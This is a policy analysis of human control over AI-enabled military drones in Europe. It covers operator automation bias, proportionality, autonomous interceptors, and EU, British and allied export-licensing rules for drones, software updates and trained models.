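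*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used paid online participants with little reason to be careful. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure made people rely more on automation in some studies and less in others. An operator with seven seconds may therefore reject good targets as well as approve bad ones. None of these experiments used drone crews with live video, so their percentages are not estimates of how often a German operator would approve a wrong strike.

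Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer. A ground station could show the video without a label, ask the operator what the object is, and only then display the software's classification. This would add several seconds per target, which is feasible for an operator with three drones but not for one with 18. It would also produce a record of how often crew and software disagree. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on civilian drone swarms, argues that control depends on what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether they can override it, and how organisations judge their decisions. An operator whose commander demands an explanation only for rejected targets will soon approve most of them.

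### Who judges proportionality?

A proportionality judgement weighs expected civilian harm against military gain, and software can help only with estimating the harm. It can estimate how many people are in a building, but it has no comparable measure of the gain, which depends on what the commander plans to do next. Commanders can easily give the harm estimate too much weight because it is a number, and an estimate that is too low makes an attack look acceptable.

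Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, has written about human control in combat in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) and *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026). In *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?*, an episode of the podcast Europe Inside Out, Dorsey rejected the claim that precautions to protect civilians are no longer "feasible" once war moves at machine speed. Dorsey is right, because the duty covers only feasible precautions, and accepting the claim would let an army reduce that duty by buying faster software. Dorsey wants designers to build in legal requirements from the start, including interfaces that leave the human in charge.

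Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Dorsey and Marta Bo among works warning that decision-support software could turn officers into passive recipients of its output. Kahn's team blames people and procedures more than the technology. Still, they accept that orders to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies could do harm even if no operator is biased.

A drone operator can't make the whole judgement in a few seconds at the screen. The commander has to make most of it before launch, by limiting the area, the type of target and the acceptable harm. The operator can then check whether the scene still fits those limits. If that isn't clear in the time available, the safe default is to reject the target.

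### Interceptors are a different case

The case for autonomy is much stronger when the target is another drone. Suppose a sensor detects an attack drone 5 km away, approaching at 180 km/h, and the defenders want to hit it at least 2 km out. They have 60 seconds. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h needs 24 seconds to get there, which leaves 36 seconds to classify the object, decide and launch. If ten drones arrive together, one operator has less than four seconds for each. Waiting for approval could let some of them through to a barracks or a power station.

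A wrong decision also usually does less harm, because nobody is on board a drone. The remaining dangers are falling debris, interceptors that miss, and mistaken identity. Shooting down a rescue helicopter or a light aircraft is a much worse mistake than shooting down a friendly drone. Defenders can reduce these risks by closing the airspace, allowing automatic launches only against objects below a certain size, and switching the system on only when an attack is likely. A person then controls the place, the period and the type of target instead of approving each shot. This form of control should apply only to targets in the air. An interceptor that also dives on the soldiers who launch drones is an attack drone and needs the same approval as any other.

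German policy appears to leave room for this, though the government has avoided saying so. In the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), members of the far-right AfD asked how weapons would stay effective against swarms too large for human control. The defence ministry answered for the government that there was no such danger, since the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law. That doesn't explain how a soldier would approve ten interceptions in 36 seconds. In the same reply, the government rejects only fully autonomous weapons beyond human control and accepts autonomous functions under human control. This would probably allow an interceptor that a soldier activates for an hour in closed airspace.

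### Could more autonomy mean fewer mistakes?

Supporters of autonomy argue that the alternative to a machine in combat is a frightened person who has slept for three hours and is watching a video feed that keeps breaking up. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

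The argument is strongest for terminal guidance. If jamming cuts the video in the last seconds, a drone steered by hand may crash into whatever is nearby, while one that holds its lock is more likely to hit the object the operator approved. The argument is weaker for choosing targets, because an army can replace a tired operator with a rested one or have a jammed drone turn back. Drones with the same software may also all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas tired operators make their mistakes separately. In a similar failure in air defence in 2003, an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew.

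Testing the claim would require comparing crews alone, software alone, and crews with software on the same recorded flights. Some crews should be rested and others awake for 20 hours. Some recordings should have the breaks and noise that jamming causes, and the recordings need to include many civilian vehicles. Testers need to count wrong strikes separately from missed targets.

Such a test has to be large. If software halved the rate of wrong strikes from 1% to 0.5%, showing this reliably would take about 4,700 cases for each side if they judged different recordings, and possibly fewer if both judged the same ones. The results would also need checking in combat, where a second drone would have to film the strikes because the attacking drone destroys its own records. Until a ministry has results like these, the claim that machines make fewer mistakes justifies letting a drone finish an approved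 attack but not choose a new target.

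## How do export rules treat European drones and military software?

A government can require its own soldiers to approve every drone strike and still let a company sell the same drone to an army that does not require approval. Helsing's HX-2 could technically strike without approval. Export licences determine whether a foreign customer gets a version that does this, and the EU's common criteria for granting them do not mention autonomy.

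### Who grants the licence?

EU law separates transfers, which move military goods between member states, from exports, which take them out of the EU. A directive sets common rules for transfers, while each government decides on its own exports, according to a Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus V (Defence Readiness)* (2026). Both systems use the EU's Common Military List, which has 22 product categories.

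For exports, governments have agreed on minimum standards in Common Position 2008/944, which obliges them to assess every application against eight criteria. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) contains the current version. Under the first four criteria, a government must refuse a licence if:

- the export would breach its international obligations, such as an embargo or a treaty
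- there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods to commit or facilitate internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war
- the export would provoke or prolong an armed conflict inside the buyer's country
- there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the goods aggressively against another country.

Governments only have to take the other four criteria into account: the security of member states and their allies, the buyer's record on terrorism and international law, the risk that the goods end up with somebody else, and whether the buyer can afford them without harming its development.

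Two governments can disagree about whether selling to the same buyer carries a "clear" risk. If one member state has refused a sale in the past three years, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical one, but may still approve it.

The 2025 revision usefully added the word "facilitate." The 2008 text covered weapons that a buyer might use to violate the laws of war, so a supplier could have argued that it didn't cover AI decision-support software, which doesn't fire weapons. That argument is much harder to make under the new wording, because a program that proposes targets could facilitate an unlawful strike.

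Goods with both civilian and military uses, such as thermal cameras, fall under the EU's dual-use regulation of 2021. The list of controlled goods is the same in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. The Common Position's eight criteria also apply to listed goods if there are serious grounds to believe that the end user will be an army or a security force.

### One drone, two lists

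If a company ships a finished loitering munition, the licence for the weapon normally covers the software on board. The individual parts matter for licensing when the company sells them separately, sends them to a factory abroad, or updates them later.

| Part | Where it normally falls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Military list, if built for military use | Some civilian drones can do the same job |
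| Warhead | Military list | Few |
| Camera and processor | Dual-use list, or neither list | Ordinary commercial parts may need no licence |
| Guidance software | Military list, if specially designed for the weapon | The same program may steer civilian drones |
| Trained model | Military list, if specially designed for the weapon | A general model can become military after it leaves Europe |
| Later updates | The same entry as the software they replace | A licence may name the product without limiting what it does |

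The system works well for the first two rows. The dual-use list even covers civilian drones that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. Customs officers can also count the items in a shipment.

Export control lists work less well for AI, which a state can also buy as software alone, as Goussac and Boulanin point out. Suppose a European company trains a model on public photographs to find vehicles in aerial pictures and sells the model to a foreign army, which retrains it on its own images of tanks. The army then has military software, but the file that left Europe was a civilian product and probably on neither list. The EU regulation lets authorities require a licence for unlisted goods with a military use, but this applies mainly to countries under an arms embargo. The army of a country with a poor human rights record and no embargo could therefore buy the model without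 any official checking the sale.

Transferring a file by email or download counts as an export under both systems, but no customs officer sees the file leave, so the authorities depend on the company's own records. Limits on quantity are also less effective. A licence for 500 drones limits how many drones the buyer gets, but a buyer that can extract the model may copy it onto any number of its own drones. Under the Common Position, governments must consider the risk of reverse engineering and whether the buyer can protect the technology. For an AI weapon, these two points deserve as much attention as the number of units.

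The largest gap in the rules is software updates. A government might license a drone that waits for an operator's approval, and a year later the supplier might send an update that removes that step. The original assessment would still seem to hold, because the criteria mainly concern the buyer, and neither the buyer nor the product's name has changed. To close the gap, the licence would have to specify what the drone may do without a human and require a new application if that changes.

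The Common Position already lets governments check exports afterwards by requiring buyers to agree to "specific verification mechanisms". These could include letting inspectors compare the software on a drone with the licensed version. Buyers may dislike such inspections, but they are easier than checking how a buyer uses a rifle.

Updates also give the exporting state influence over the buyer, because an AI weapon soon loses much of its value without them. If the state licenses each update separately, it can stop supplying a buyer that misuses the weapon, but it gives up most of that influence if it approves five years of updates in advance.

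### A missing criterion

None of the eight criteria covers whether a weapon can choose its own targets or whether the buyer intends to keep a human in control. An official could consider these questions under the criterion on the laws of war, but only by arguing that autonomy creates a clear risk of serious violations by that particular buyer.

EU member states may apply stricter rules than the Common Position, but none is known to have published a criterion on autonomy. Britain's Strategic Export Licensing Criteria cover much the same ground as the EU's and do not include one either. Germany's political principles on arms exports, tightened in 2019, cover small arms and inspections in the buyer's country but not autonomous weapons. Officials may still raise the question of autonomy in private, but companies can't design for an unpublished rule and parliaments can't check whether anyone applied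 it.

The first criterion could bring in such a rule indirectly, because it requires states to refuse exports that would be inconsistent with their obligations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its protocols. If the current UN talks produce a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, governments that accept it will have to apply it to their exports even if the Common Position isn't amended. That can't happen before 2028. Otherwise, the next scheduled opportunity to add such a rule is the review of the Common Position, due by 15 April 2030.

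### Can home orders keep a factory open?

Arms makers say that their own governments buy too little to sustain production. The claim is stronger for drones with AI than for shells, because software costs money to maintain every year. Suppose a company spends €50 million developing a drone and €15 million a year on the engineers who keep its software up to date. If its home army buys 4,350 drones over three years, these costs add about €22,000 to the price of each. If the company also exports the same number, they add only about €11,000. If the army then buys only 500 replacements a year, the engineers alone cost €30,000 per drone.

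Exports would help this company, but the home government could instead pay the €15 million itself to keep control over where the drone goes. The sum is 1.5% of the €1 billion that the Bundestag allows for each of its first two suppliers of loitering munitions. Few finance ministries would choose to pay it if a foreign customer offered to do so.

Under Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, officials are asked to consider from the start whether other countries might want a product. In a ministerial statement, the government also linked its export policy to an aspiration to become Europe's leading defence exporter (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Designing for export can weaken control if officials drop a safeguard that foreign buyers dislike. It can also strengthen control, because a company that puts autonomous search in a separate module can sell the drone without it.

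Rising export totals alone do not show that governments have lowered their standards. Germany approved a record €13.3 billion of arms exports in 2024, but about €8.1 billion of this was for Ukraine, which was defending itself against an invasion.

### Moving parts and models inside the EU

A drone maker that buys a camera in one member state and software in another may need a licence for each transfer. An individual licence covers one transfer, and a global licence covers a range of one supplier's transfers to approved recipients. A general licence lets any company that meets its published conditions make deliveries without applying for each one.

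The Defence Readiness Omnibus, which also loosened the EU's tender rules, makes general licences more common. Every member state will have to publish one for transfers between certified suppliers and recipients and another for industrial partnerships across EU borders, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU defence laws promise speed, collaboration, and industrial growth* (2026). The partnership licence also covers software and technology sent electronically, according to the text the Council of the EU agreed with Parliament in June. Once it applies, a company in Munich could send its partner in Toulouse a retrained model every week without applying for a licence each time.

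National authorities certify companies based on their record, staff and internal controls, which must include tracing of transfers, and check them at least every three years. For projects with EU defence funding, a government may not demand a separate end-use certificate if the funding contract already forbids participants from sharing the product without authorisation, so the contract replaces part of the licensing office's check.

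The Good Lobby objects that general licences allow unlimited transfers to the same recipients over several years, which makes it harder to find out where components for drones and autonomous systems end up. The Commission answers that governments keep their existing safeguards. They can attach export limits to a licence, ask for assurances about the end user, and suspend a licence to protect essential security interests.

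The Commission is right about the legal powers, but an authority can use them only if it knows what companies have sent. The directive tells governments to avoid disproportionate reporting on electronic transfers and singles out records of quantity, value and date. Quantity and value mean little for a file that anyone can copy, but an investigator needs the date to work out which version of a model each company had. Governments still have to write the directive into national law, and they could keep a simple log of versions and recipients without slowing anyone down.

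The same reform affects exports more than its title suggests. Once a German component is built into a French drone, France decides whether the drone may leave the EU. Germany can influence that decision only through conditions it set when it transferred the component.

### When partners disagree about a buyer

In 2018 Britain reached an outline agreement to sell Saudi Arabia 48 Eurofighter jets, which it builds with Germany, Italy and Spain. Germany stopped arms exports to the kingdom later that year, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and dropped its objection to the sale only in January 2024. British officials and companies saw this as a reason not to share the next project with Germany.

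France, Germany and Spain signed a treaty in 2021 to prevent disputes over defence exports, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*. The signatories are expected to look favourably on exports from joint programmes and object to them less often. The British industry group ADS and its French counterpart had asked for Britain to join, and both welcomed its membership.

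The treaty also has a rule for cases where one country's parts make up less than 20% of the final system's value, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK's accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls*. That country normally approves the parts without delay, whoever the final buyer is. At the roughly €61,500 that Germany is paying for each HX-2, 20% would be about €12,300. Guidance software could easily cost less than that per drone and still determine what the weapon hits, so a threshold based on value is a much better fit for landing gear than for targeting software.

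The treaty covers only items on the Common Military List, according to Britain's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026), so dual-use cameras and chips remain under the ordinary rules. Britain also says it will keep assessing every application against its own criteria. The Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report* describes membership as compatible with robust standards. That is true in principle, but the treaty is meant to reduce objections, and it will have failed if governments object as often as before.

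A British decision from September 2024 shows how joint programmes narrow a government's options. Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 arms export licences for Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel might use the goods in serious violations of the laws of war. The suspension covered parts for military aircraft, including drones, and equipment that helps with ground targeting. It largely exempted parts for the F-35, because Britain supplies these to a shared international pool and said it could not cut off one country without disrupting the whole fleet. If European drones come to depend on shared stocks of parts and software, governments will face the same problem with them.

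### American approval and Chinese parts

A European government can approve an arms sale and still need permission from Washington. American rules on military technology still apply to a part after it is built into another product, however small its share of the price. In 2018 a sale of French Scalp cruise missiles to Egypt stalled because the missile contained an American component. Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, said that France would have to reduce its dependence on such parts.

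American export rules for commercial and dual-use goods are looser than those for military goods. For most destinations, they apply to a foreign product only when controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The limit is lower for some countries, and for some technologies any amount counts. A commercial processor in a drone would usually fall under these rules, so a European exporter has to know which American list each part is on, as well as what it costs.

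A drone could meet SAFE's limit on outside components and still need American approval before its owner could resell it.

Small drones depend on Chinese motors, batteries, magnets and cameras, which gives China a hold over their supply. Beijing has required export licences for some drone parts since 2023. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio, which had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. The British Army has since ordered Skydio drones.

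Replacing Chinese parts costs less than designing out American ones, but it takes time. A ministry can stockpile Chinese motors for years, but a stockpile of American military components would not remove the need for US approval of every export sale, including one ten years from now. European governments that want to decide on their own exports should therefore replace American parts first, while those worried about supplies in a war should start with Chinese ones.

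### What Ukraine's exports change

Ukraine sold almost no weapons abroad after February 2022 because its own army needed them. By 2025 its factories could build far more than the state could afford to order, and that September President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would allow controlled exports. Arrangements for direct sales to other governments followed in July 2026.

European armies get cheap Ukrainian drones that soldiers have used in combat, but they have to run the tests and legal reviews themselves. Deliveries could also be delayed in a crisis, because Ukraine will put its own soldiers first if the front needs the drones. Buyers should ask which of their orders Ukraine could delay, and keep a second supplier.

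European manufacturers face Ukrainian competitors with lower prices and more experience. Makers of short-range drones are the most threatened. Makers of longer-range weapons can still offer deeper integration with NATO systems and factories that are not under Russian attack. SAFE's origin rules will not protect European manufacturers much, since they treat Ukrainian parts like European ones.

Ukraine is not an EU member, so the Common Position doesn't bind it. A Ukrainian company could in principle sell a drone to a country that Germany had refused to supply. But Ukraine has its own strong reason to be careful, because a drone sold to the wrong buyer could end up in a Russian laboratory. In joint production, the export licence depends on where the factory is. Drones that Auterion Airlogix builds near Munich need a German licence to leave the EU, while the same design built in Ukraine needs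 a Ukrainian one. If a German company sends its technology to a factory in Ukraine, German officials must consider how Ukraine might use the finished product and where else it might go.

### Canadian cameras on Turkish drones

Supporters of looser rules argue that allies need to rely on each other's parts, that exports pay for better weapons at home, and that a buyer who is refused will go elsewhere. Opponents answer that controls matter most for the weapons now in demand, and that a government can't recall a drone after exporting it. Both sides can cite the Bayraktar TB2, the Turkish armed drone that Ukraine and Poland bought, as evidence.

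Early TB2 drones carried a Canadian camera that found targets and marked them with a laser. Canada had frozen new arms permits for Turkey in 2019, after Turkey's offensive in northern Syria, but made an exception for these cameras in 2020. That autumn Azerbaijan used TB2s in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Canada suspended the permits and investigated, and in April 2021 it cancelled 29 of them because it concluded that Turkey had broken its assurances about where the cameras would be used.

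The case supports the opponents on one point, because the drone relied on a single component to find and strike its targets. A rule that exempts parts below a certain share of a system's price could miss such a component, or the software that now does a similar job.

But strict licensing didn't prevent the diversion either, even though Canadian officials had examined the sale individually and obtained assurances. After Canada's refusal, Turkey switched to its own camera, so Canada lost both the business and its influence over the drone. If the refusal had grounded the TB2, it would also have hurt Ukraine, which used the drone against Russian columns in early 2022.

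Canada acted only after researchers and journalists had found Canadian cameras on drones in the war. The EU pays for similar work through iTrace, a project that documents diverted weapons in conflict areas. In March, the Council of the EU (2026) agreed to keep supporting it. Investigators can read the serial number on a camera in a wreck, but a copied AI model has no such number unless its developer hides a mark in it. A drone that explodes on its target may also leave no memory to examine.

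Easier rules are therefore reasonable for airframes, motors and other hardware moving between European partners, since these can be traced and delaying them has little benefit. Target-recognition models should need a separate licence, whatever their share of the price. Each buyer should receive a marked copy, and an update that lets the drone do more without a human should require a new licensing decision. This would add some paperwork to a small number of sales. It would also let governments tell from the software itself which customer had passed it on, which Canada could not do in 2020.
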